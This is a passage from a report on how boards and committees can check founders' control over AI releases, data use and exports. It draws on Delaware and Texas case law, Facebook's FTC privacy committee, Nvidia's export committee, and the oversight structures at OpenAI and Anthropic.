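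If Norwick had told investors before listing that the committee was permanent, abolishing it during a dispute would look less fair. But Strine noted that Black could have removed Hollinger's whole board before signing the November agreement. The ruling also left Black's holding company free to use its majority in later elections. So even if a judge restored Norwick's committee, the founder might replace its members at the next annual meeting.

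### Moelis and the law that followed

A founder can also use a contract to prevent an independent committee from forming. Kenneth Moelis did this when his investment bank, Moelis & Company, went public in 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement that required his written consent for 18 kinds of board action. The agreement also entitled his chosen directors to a proportionate share of the seats on every committee, so the board couldn't create a wholly independent one without his permission.

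A pension fund challenged the agreement in 2023. In February 2024, the court held in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* that most of the disputed terms were invalid (Laster, 2024). The judge reasoned that section 141(a) puts the board in charge of a company unless the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. An ordinary commercial contract may limit a board's choices, but this agreement reorganized the company's internal governance and left directors unable to do much without Moelis. The clause on committees also violated section 141(c), which lets the board decide who serves on them.

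Laster thought Moelis could have obtained most of the same powers lawfully through the certificate or a special share. He objected to putting them in a separate contract. The distinction matters because a founder who controls the board can arrange a contract without the shareholder vote that an amendment to the certificate usually needs.

Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the corporation statute. The current Delaware Code lets a company agree with current or prospective shareholders to restrict its own actions, or to seek approval from particular people or bodies before acting. The contract can't include a term that would be unlawful in the certificate or that conflicts with the company's actual certificate. The change applies to older agreements too, but not to lawsuits already pending, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses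 Moelis Decision*.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision without deciding whether he was right about section 141(a). It held that the terms were at most voidable, so they stood unless someone challenged them in time. The fund's claim arose in 2014, when the company signed the agreement, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains. The fund bought shares that November but didn't sue until March 2023, which was too late, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026).

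Under Section 122(18), Norwick could sign a contract giving investors a right to enforce the AI veto, or one giving its founder a right to block any independent committee. The founder's contract could remain in force after the founder lost a majority of the votes. Moelis held 96.8% of the votes when his bank listed and less than half by the time of Laster's ruling, but the agreement still promised him a majority of the board's seats.

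The duties that come with such powers are less clear. *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) examines when a contract under section 122(18) makes a shareholder a controlling shareholder, who owes duties to the company and its other investors. If courts often found that it did, large investors might hesitate to accept a right to block AI releases, for fear of being sued over how they used it.

### What changes for a Texas company

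Texas's default rules make some changes harder for a founder with a narrow majority. Under section 21.364 of the Texas Business Organizations Code, amending the certificate (called a certificate of formation in Texas) takes two-thirds of the votes unless it sets a lower requirement. If Norwick were a Texas company, its founder's 501 votes wouldn't be enough. Texas also requires written consents to be unanimous unless the certificate allows otherwise, so the founder would usually have to call a meeting.

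These rules would do little to restrain Musk, who has well over two-thirds of SpaceX's votes. He is also unusually hard to dismiss, because only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls that class. Even SpaceX's full board couldn't dismiss him for ignoring a committee's refusal.

It is also unclear whether a Texas judge would protect a committee as Strine did. The Texas Lawbook contrasts Delaware's willingness to block unfair but technically lawful actions with Texas's approach since it passed Senate Bill 29 in 2025. According to *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (Truth on the Market, 2026), that law strengthened directors' legal protection, narrowed shareholders' rights to inspect company records, and made lawsuits harder to plead. Texas courts still enforce directors' duties, but a shareholder might have trouble getting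 the evidence for a case like *Hollinger*.

Few shareholders could bring a derivative suit against SpaceX's directors, because the company requires them to own at least 3% of its stock. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* put that stake at roughly $37 billion, based on the company's own valuation of $1.25 trillion. Fortune put it at $45 billion, based on the valuation expected before the listing, and said only Musk would probably own enough stock to sue. Many other shareholder claims must go to arbitration, where there is no public trial.

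In *Hollinger*, however, the company itself, acting through its independent directors, sued Black. A limit on shareholder lawsuits wouldn't prevent such a suit. An AI committee should therefore have authority to hire lawyers and sue in the company's name if someone bypasses it. It would need to act quickly, since a founder with enough votes could replace the directors who authorized the lawsuit.

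### Whether directors may refuse a profitable release

Directors can lawfully forgo revenue. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) describes the traditional duty of an ordinary company's directors as maximizing value for shareholders. But if a committee blocks a release because it fears lawsuits or lost customers, a judge applying the business judgment rule wouldn't normally check whether those would have cost more than the release would have earned.

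Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also lets directors rely in good faith on experts whom the company selected with reasonable care, which could include the outside evaluators who tested a model. Under section 102(b)(7), the certificate of incorporation can protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A director who refuses a release after reading a worrying test report therefore has little reason to fear personal liability.

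The legal risk is greater if directors of an ordinary corporation say they are sacrificing shareholders' interests for the public. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected a takeover defense that the directors of Craigslist justified partly as protecting its culture of public service. The court held that directors of a for-profit company couldn't pursue a policy openly aimed at not maximizing its value for shareholders. An AI committee at such a company can usually justify blocking a deployment as being in the company's own interests, but this is harder when the deployment would harm strangers and nobody could trace the harm to the model.

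Public benefit status removes most of this difficulty for a company such as Anthropic. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, directors who balance profit against the public interest satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

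Public benefit status makes a refusal easier to defend but doesn't require one, and the same protection covers directors who approve a risky model after considering the danger. To sue over the directors' balancing duty, shareholders of a listed company need only 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock between them, whichever is less. Many pension funds could meet this threshold, but they would still have trouble winning. Open Casebook calls the duty "a bit toothless" because directors without a conflict can avoid liability for balancing badly.

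A founder who disliked a refusal would therefore do better to replace the directors than to sue them.

### Why terms set before listing tend to last

Investors lose most of their bargaining power once a company lists, and Delaware's amendment procedure then favors whoever controls the board. Section 242(b)(1) requires the directors to propose most changes to the certificate before shareholders vote on them. Even if all of Norwick's public shareholders wanted to add an AI veto to the certificate, the founder's four directors could decline to propose it. If the directors did propose it, the founder's 501 votes could still defeat it.

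Investors can also lose in court if they object too late. Buyers of Moelis shares had notice of the founder's agreement when they invested, and the fund that challenged it lost because it had waited too long. The same principle could help a committee if Norwick gave investors a contractual right to protect it, because later shareholders who disliked the arrangement might be too late to challenge it.

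Even with good timing, the pension funds failed to change SpaceX's terms, including Musk's protection from dismissal. IR Impact's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance ahead of blockbuster $1.75 trn IPO* (2026) called that protection unprecedented for the head of a newly public company. SpaceX had enough eager buyers to ignore some very large investors. A company that needed a few particular investors to complete its offering would have more reason to accept an AI committee.

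### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders can still use annual meetings to ask for more oversight of AI. In 2024 Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm that promotes social causes, proposed that Alphabet, Google's parent company, write responsibility for AI into its audit committee's charter. The proposal failed. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half the votes, so no proposal could pass if both opposed it.

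The overall result of such a vote can therefore understate other investors' support. If founders hold 51% of the votes and oppose a proposal that wins 25%, about half of the remaining votes supported it, assuming everyone voted. At SpaceX, where shareholders other than Musk hold about 18% of the votes, a proposal that he opposed and most of them supported might win only 10% of the total. Companies could make this clearer by reporting the founder's votes separately.

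Tesla's November 2025 vote on xAI shows how hard these results can be to interpret. Shareholders considered a nonbinding proposal for Tesla to invest in Musk's AI company, which was a question about business rather than safety. Occhino reports about 1.06 billion votes in favor, 916 million against and 473 million abstentions. Supporters had 54% of the votes cast for or against, but the proposal failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which reduced support to 43%. The totals don't separate Musk's votes from those of other shareholders. In January 2026, Tesla nevertheless disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI.

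Texas lets listed companies restrict shareholder proposals further, and SpaceX has done so. A shareholder needs $1 million of stock or a 3% stake to submit a proposal, according to Gadget Review's *Zero Recourse*. Under the thresholds the SEC set in 2020, $2,000 of stock held for three years was enough. A large pension fund can easily afford $1 million of SpaceX shares, but many individual investors and small advocacy groups can't.

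Section 21.373 of the Texas code also requires the sponsor to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Since Musk has about 82% of SpaceX's votes, anyone proposing an AI committee there would have to ask Musk to support it.

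## Committees for data protection and export compliance

Regulators have sometimes succeeded where shareholders failed in obtaining a board committee that a controlling owner can't easily dismiss. These cases involved personal data and military secrets, and they are relevant because the proposed AI committee would cover data governance and export compliance as well as releases.

### Why these mandates differ from AI risk

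Few laws forbid the release of a dangerous model, so a committee that reviews releases mostly has to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. For personal data and exports, lawmakers and regulators have already settled much of that question. A committee can't make it lawful to ship chips without a required export license, but it can block a shipment that management wrongly believes is lawful, or a lawful one that the committee considers unwise.

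| | AI release | Use of personal data | Export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Mostly the company | Lawmakers, regulators and the company's own promises to users | Mostly the US Commerce and State departments |
| What the committee can approve | Almost any release | Only lawful uses, some of which need users' consent | Only exports that need no license or already have one |
| Where it can turn if it is unsure | Outside evaluators | Lawyers and, in some cases, a regulator | The Commerce Department, which can issue a license or an advisory opinion |
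| A typical failure | The company misjudges a danger | A product team uses data in a way users never agreed to | A buyer secretly passes the goods on |

Directors also face more legal pressure over data protection and exports. Under *Caremark*, directors who ignored signs of smuggling would have a weaker defense than directors who misjudged a lawful release.

An AI company that misuses data can be ordered to delete its models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models. Everalbum had trained them on photos from users it had allegedly misled.

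### Facebook's privacy committee

Facebook, now called Meta, is the best-known case of a government requiring a privacy committee at a company whose founder had voting control. In 2012 the company settled FTC charges that it had misled users about who could see their information. The order banned such misstatements and required a program to protect privacy. In 2018, journalists reported that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users through a quiz app.

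After investigating for more than a year, the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (2019), Simons, Phillips and Wilson, the three commissioners who approved the settlement, accused the company of letting financial considerations affect how it enforced its rules on app developers. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 23% of its 2018 profit, without admitting the allegations. It also accepted new rules for its board in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the order lasts at least 20 years.

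Every member of the privacy committee must be an independent director who can understand compliance programs and data policies. A nominating committee, also made up of independent directors, decides who qualifies. The board needs the nominating committee's recommendation to add or remove privacy committee members or to nominate directors.

The order also protects members from the founder's votes. Shareholders can't remove a member over good-faith work on the committee unless holders of two-thirds of all votes agree. Facebook had to write this rule into its certificate of incorporation and can't change it while the order lasts. Mark Zuckerberg held roughly 60% of the votes in 2019, so he would have needed about a sixth of the remaining votes to remove a member on those grounds. The order requires a shareholder vote, although the FTC's press release, quoted in Open MIC's *Regulator Fines Facebook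 $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy*, described the requirement as a supermajority of the board.

This protection applies only when shareholders remove a director, not when they decline to reelect one. The nominating committee could keep proposing a member whom Zuckerberg disliked, but he could use his majority of the votes to elect someone else. He also elects the directors who sit on the nominating committee.

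The committee's strongest power is over staff. Facebook needs its approval to appoint the officers who run the privacy program, and can't remove them without a majority vote of the committee. Zuckerberg therefore can't fire these officers on his own for giving the directors bad news. EU law similarly forbids companies to dismiss data protection officers for doing their job.

Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify quarterly that the privacy program complies with the order, and annually that the company complies with the whole order. Zuckerberg may rely on his own knowledge, certifications from staff and summaries of privacy reviews and incidents. But Simons and colleagues warned that a false certification could bring him civil and criminal penalties.

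An outside assessor examines the privacy program every two years. Facebook chooses the assessor, subject to approval by the committee and the FTC, and needs the committee's consent to dismiss them. The assessor can't rely mainly on management's assurances and must meet the committee at least once a quarter, partly without executives present. An AI committee could use almost the same terms for the evaluators who test its company's models.

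### What the order left to Zuckerberg

The order did not give the committee power to block a product. Before Facebook launches a new or modified product, its staff must review the privacy risks and record whether they approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. Compliance officers send a quarterly report on these reviews to Zuckerberg and the assessor. Management briefs the committee each quarter on material risks, so the directors might first hear of a risky product after its launch.

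The FTC said in a fact sheet that the committee would review all material privacy issues and decisions, but the order itself mostly provides for briefings and discussions. The committee therefore had only oversight of products, though it had approval power over important staff and the assessor.

Zuckerberg remained chairman and chief executive and kept his majority of the votes. The order also left directors' legal duties unchanged, so committee members owed no legal duty to the users whose data they were supposed to protect.

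Simons and colleagues argued that the order ended Zuckerberg's ability to make privacy decisions alone. They thought it unrealistic to expect a court to remove him as chief executive or take away much of his voting power. They also doubted that a court would have ordered changes to Facebook's board structure, because the FTC hadn't alleged that the structure was illegal.

Two commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, blamed the violations on Facebook's business model, which used people's behavior to target advertisements (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, 2019). According to JD Supra, he objected that the settlement did not meaningfully change the company's structure or financial incentives and let Facebook decide for itself how much privacy was appropriate.

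The majority was probably right about what a court would have ordered. That was a good reason to settle, but it doesn't show that the committee would work. Chopra's objection would apply to an AI company too. If a company earns money by launching products quickly, directors who can only ask questions will have trouble slowing it down.

### The 2023 allegations and the shareholder settlement

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of violating the order and proposed to tighten it. Facebook had promised in 2018 to stop sharing users' private information with apps they hadn't opened for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving it. The FTC also alleged that Meta misled parents about Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13. Meta had said children could communicate only with contacts their parents approved, but coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with other people.

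Most of this happened before the committee existed. The alleged misstatements about Messenger Kids ended in July 2019, and Facebook announced in July 2020 that it had fixed the problem with inactive apps, only about two months after the order took effect. These allegations therefore provide little evidence about whether the committee did its job.

The assessor's findings are more relevant. The FTC reported that the assessor found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program after the order took effect. This suggests that outside review could detect problems that neither the committee nor management had prevented.

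As a remedy, the agency proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program fully complied with the order. This would have given an outsider something close to approval power over launches, which the agency did not propose giving to the directors on the privacy committee. Meta called the action a political stunt and sued to stop it.

Shareholders sued separately in Delaware, alleging that Zuckerberg and other current and former directors had failed to make the company comply with the 2012 order and had agreed to overpay the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They wanted the defendants to reimburse the company for more than $8 billion in penalties and other costs. The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. The settlement, disclosed that November, was for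 $190 million, less than 4% of the FTC's penalty.

The case concerned the board's conduct before the privacy committee existed, and it settled before a judge decided whether the directors had breached their duties. The settlement shows that a *Caremark* claim can be expensive for directors, but the case reached trial only seven years after shareholders first sued in 2018. The threat of such a slow lawsuit is a poor substitute for a committee that can stop a misuse of data before it happens.

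### How export controls apply to AI

Export controls restrict who can receive sensitive goods, software and know-how. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover most commercial technology, including advanced chips. Separate State Department rules cover weapons and some space technology, so a company that makes rockets and AI models may have to follow both sets of rules.

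The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it often changes which chips a company can sell. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell more advanced chips to approved Chinese customers (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). Beijing then refused to let Chinese companies buy them, according to Tom's Hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes former officials' concerns about trading national security decisions for commercial concessions or government revenue. Because the rules change often, a committee needs to know which ones apply on the day a shipment leaves.

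In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to export the weights of some of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. More general restrictions can still apply, for example if a company knows that a buyer will use its technology to develop weapons. But export regulations mostly exempt software and technology that a company has published. A company may therefore be able to post a model's weights publicly without violating them, even if the release is dangerous.

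A company can export technical data without shipping anything. Emailing a controlled chip design to a supplier abroad counts as an export, and giving an engineer in another country access to the file can also count as one.

Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum because of export rules, though it dropped the case in 2025. A committee that told managers to hire only citizens could therefore expose the company to a similar suit.

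The hardest cases involve buyers who may pass goods on. Chinese AI companies began buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after the Trump administration suspended an earlier rule in May 2025, according to Financial News (2026). The Commerce Department issued guidance on such purchases in June 2026.

A seller can break the law without intending to help a smuggler. According to guidance summarized in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the government may treat a company as having known about a violation if it notices "red flags" it can't explain and goes ahead anyway. Deliberately ignoring bad news can increase the penalty.

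Suppose a three-month-old cloud company in Malaysia orders $200 million of AI servers and won't name its customers. The sales team wants the revenue, and there is no proof that the order is illegal. An export committee's charter could let the head of trade compliance put the order on hold and allow only the committee to release it. The directors could then ask to inspect the data center or see the customer's contracts, or they could have the company apply for an export license. If the red flags remained, they would refuse the order. Staff would still handle thousands of routine shipments, but a sales executive could not overrule a warning.

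Independent directors also need to use judgment about some lawful sales. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party objected that Nvidia had given extensive technical support to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. The letter linked DeepSeek to Chinese military systems, while Nvidia described the relationship as a way to improve its products. Even if such support was lawful, independent directors might have decided that it wasn't worth the security and political risks.

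### Nvidia's export control committee

Nvidia gave a board committee specific responsibility for these questions in November 2026, after months of scrutiny. Warren's June letter listed several prosecutions over smuggled Nvidia chips, including a case in which prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send about $510 million of servers to China. She said the issue fell within the audit committee's authority and asked whether the committee had commissioned an independent evaluation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said publicly that there was no evidence of diversion.

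Huang resigned on November 12. CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales* reported that he left over revelations of affairs with a subordinate and with a suspected Chinese spy. The suspected spy had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, according to *Nvidia’s board sets up an export control committee after Huang’s exit* (Stanciuc, 2026). China denies that she worked for its intelligence services. The board had already hired a former prosecutor to investigate.

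Five days after the resignation, Nvidia announced a standing National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs who had joined the board in July, became the committee's chair. The other members are Stephen Neal, a lawyer, and John Dabiri, a professor of aeronautics and mechanical engineering at the California Institute of Technology. The committee will meet at least quarterly, with and without management, and will hire outside experts in law, national security and trade.

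The most useful part of the arrangement is that Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, on daily operations. Staff who suspect a customer of smuggling can therefore go to directors without asking an executive's permission. Facebook's committee has power over hiring or firing its compliance officers, but Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention a similar power.

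Nvidia described the committee's role as "oversight" and did not mention a power to block a sale. Directors could ask the compliance team to hold a suspicious shipment, and the committee's charter could grant more authority than Nvidia announced. If it doesn't, Kress could overrule the directors unless the full board intervened. To block individual orders, the committee would also need a way to make decisions between its quarterly meetings.

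Nvidia's management could tighten its controls without such a committee. Tom's Hardware reported earlier in 2026 that the company had cut its list of authorized customers in Asia and sent inspectors to check whether buyers were genuine. The committee might keep up that pressure when public attention fades, but in early December it was less than three weeks old and had no useful record yet.

Nvidia is also an imperfect model for a newly listed AI company. It has traded publicly since 1999, its shares carry one vote each, and Huang owned less than 4% of them. The board created the committee after he had resigned, so the committee never had to oppose him. The case shows that a board may create such a committee in a crisis, but it provides little evidence about whether the committee could restrain a founder with most of the votes.

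### Government security committees at defense contractors

The strongest precedent for restraining a controlling owner comes from defense. A US company needs a facility security clearance to do classified work, and a company under foreign control is normally ineligible. Under 32 CFR Part 117, it can still get or keep a clearance if it limits the owner's influence, commonly through a special security agreement with the owner and the Defense Department.

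Under such an agreement, the owner's representatives may sit on the board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The outside directors must be US citizens who can obtain security clearances, and they generally can't have had earlier ties to the company or its owner. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency must approve them.

These directors and any executives on the board who hold security clearances form a permanent government security committee. It oversees the protection of classified information and compliance with export controls. The owner's representatives can't join the committee or see the classified information. The company must also control visits, emails and calls between its staff and the owner, so that staff don't disclose technical secrets in ordinary business meetings.

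A stricter arrangement, called a proxy agreement, transfers most of the owner's voting power to US citizens approved by the government. The owner keeps a say over only a few major decisions, such as selling the company, merging it or filing for bankruptcy.

A government security committee can work at a listed company with a controlling shareholder. Leonardo DRS, a US defense contractor, has one alongside the usual board committees. When it listed on Nasdaq in 2022, the Italian company Leonardo held about 80% of its shares. Leonardo can't freely choose the security committee's members, whereas a founder with the same share of the votes could replace an ordinary AI committee at will.

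The arrangement is enforceable because the government is also a customer. If the owner interferes, the Defense Department can suspend the clearance, and the company could lose its classified contracts. A founder who ignored an AI committee would face no comparable loss unless a major customer or regulator had made the committee a condition of doing business.

But government approval doesn't guarantee good supervision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2005 that the Defense Department couldn't ensure that its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient. In 2022 TikTok proposed a similar structure to protect US users' data, with a separate subsidiary run by government-approved directors. US officials rejected the plan, partly because they doubted they could detect violations.

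The rules would not cover an AI company merely because an American founder controlled it, and they protect the government's secrets more than the public's safety. Congress could adapt the model by requiring companies that build the most capable systems to have government-approved outside directors. That would make it much harder for a founder to abolish an AI committee, but it would let an administration reject directors for political reasons. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting officials to checking candidates' qualifications and conflicts of interest, with a right of appeal to a court.

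### One committee or several

The case for a single committee is that one decision can raise data protection, export and misuse risks together. Suppose a company wants to give a foreign hospital group a copy of a medical model trained on patients' records. Directors would need to know whether the company had a right to use the records, whether it needed an export license, and whether someone could use the model to cause harm. If three committees shared the work, each might assume that another had asked a difficult question. A single committee would review the whole proposal, and management couldn't take it to whichever committee was most likely to approve it.

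A newly listed company may also have too few independent directors for several committees. If it has only three, as Norwick does, the same people would sit on each committee and have more meetings to attend.

The main argument for separate committees is that the work differs. Export and privacy reviews depend heavily on lawyers and records, while AI reviews depend more on technical tests and judgments about uncertain harm. Members of a combined committee might also spend most of their time on compliance, where *Caremark* exposes them to more legal risk. If the company were under investigation for smuggling, for example, they could easily have little time left for AI safety.

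Combining the committees also creates a problem with access to information. A foreign scientist might be an excellent member of an AI committee but need an export license to see some technical data, and a government security committee would exclude that person entirely. A combined committee might therefore have to leave out good AI experts or withhold evidence from some of its members.

The three subjects also need different voting rules. High-risk AI releases should need the committee's approval, but staff should handle routine data uses and shipments unless a compliance officer puts one on hold. A combined committee could follow both rules if its charter stated which applies to each decision. Otherwise, an executive might treat a clean export review as permission to release the model.

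A large AI developer with enough qualified directors should probably have separate committees that share at least one member and meet jointly on any decision that raises more than one kind of risk. Each committee should be able to block a decision because of risks in its own area, even if another committee approves it. A company with only three or four independent directors could start with one committee, hold separate meetings on AI releases, and hire separate advisers for export and privacy law.

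## What OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have in place

OpenAI has a safety committee that can stop a release, and the company's agreements with two states protect that power. Anthropic leaves most release decisions to two executives, but a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of its directors. Elon Musk runs SpaceX and elects its board.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

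OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. It spent its first 90 days reviewing the company's safety and security practices.

In September 2024, OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendation for independent oversight. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI also promised it the right to approve a new set of criteria for launching models.

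OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". This left it unclear whether the committee had a veto and could delay a release that the other directors wanted, or whether it needed their agreement and was still close to being an adviser.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the business. It owns 26% of the equity and can appoint and remove every director, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The safety committee now belongs to the foundation. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety measures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

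That last power matters because thresholds cover only the dangers that someone anticipated. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee's concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to the effects of chatbots on mental health. A chatbot could harm vulnerable users without coming near a threshold for biological weapons. If the committee could act only when a model crossed a threshold, management could answer concerns about such a chatbot by saying that it had passed.

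Kolter said the agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers his committee already had, so their main effect may have been to make those powers harder to remove. Before the agreements, OpenAI's board could have rewritten them at a meeting, as Norwick's founder could. Doing so now would break a commitment to a regulator.

OpenAI also promised the states that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations. The committee can therefore defend a delay to investors more easily than most directors could, because it doesn't need to show that the delay will recoup its cost.

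The committee's power is a veto, since a release doesn't need its consent.

### Altman's role and the overlapping boards

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To block a release, the committee would have to reverse that decision, perhaps after the company had promised customers a launch date.

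The committee would also have to hear about the problem in time. It relies heavily on briefings from company leaders, although it will receive Transluce's unredacted findings from the pilot that was due to begin in December.

Altman can't lawfully override a halt, because the committee's authority comes from the nonprofit that controls his company and from an agreement with California. The foundation's board could presumably replace the committee's members with more compliant ones, but replacing Kolter would attract attention because he is the only person besides the attorney general named in the California memorandum.

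A more immediate weakness is that the two boards overlap. In November 2025, the committee's three other members also sat on the commercial company's board, according to O'Brien. Kolter did not, though he could attend its meetings as an observer and see its information on AI safety decisions. If all four members vote and a majority decides, Kolter needs two of the other three to halt a release, because a 2-2 tie would let it go ahead.

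Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement protects the nonprofit's mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mostly giving out grants. But she worries about directors who sit on both boards, telling Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The overlap has some practical value. The committee belongs to the foundation, but the commercial company releases the models, so directors on both boards can learn about launch plans early and make sure the company complies with a halt. But most of the people who vote on safety are also responsible for the company's growth.

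In September 2026, OpenAI's foundation added another director from outside the commercial board, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He observes the commercial board without a vote. His appointment makes the foundation more independent, but it would change the committee's votes only if he sat on the committee.

### Whether OpenAI's committee has stopped anything

O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has never needed to act or has delayed several models.

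Kolter described the committee's powers more mildly than the California memorandum did. He said in an interview that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which is weaker than ordering them. The written agreement is better evidence of what the committee can do, but his wording may reflect how such a committee usually works. If executives know that the directors can halt a release, they have a reason to agree to a delay before anyone votes.

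OpenAI has reason to keep the details of a dangerous model confidential, but less reason to withhold how often the committee has acted. The company could publish an annual count of delays, conditions and refusals without naming the models.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee in 2025, particularly if it could hire its own staff. He thought the commitments might matter a great deal or might turn out to be "just the words on paper". A year later, Aprill made the related point that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves.

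A stock market listing would require OpenAI to publish more. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) described the two companies as competing to list, and Anthropic filed first. If OpenAI lists with its present structure, a committee outside its board will be able to stop its products. Public shareholders won't be able to vote out the committee's members, or any director whom the foundation wants to keep. OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, so it could skip several of the usual rules on independent directors.

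### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic priced its offering on November 18 at $83 a share and sold 980 million shares, for about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A day earlier, it had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors wanted more stock than Anthropic had planned to sell, even though the shares gave them almost no control.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus filed the day before pricing, describes a "novel" structure with five classes of common stock.

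| Class | Who holds it | What the holder votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
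| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Anthropic can't dilute the founders' share of the vote by issuing more stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the company has roughly 17 billion shares in total, so the seven founders together own about 10% of it. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but at least 50.1% of the general vote.

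No single founder controls that vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. These rules make Anthropic less dependent on one person than SpaceX is, although the founders have worked together for years and may rarely disagree on important matters.

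Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable proxies to vote their shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. These extra votes add little while the founders are united, because the founders' votes already decide general matters, but they could matter more if the founders were divided.

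Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic also warned buyers of Class A stock that they would generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote or the election of directors.

### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote, can elect only the other three.

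Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit status allows directors to consider the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public. The company therefore wanted someone with no financial interest in it to hold the directors to account.

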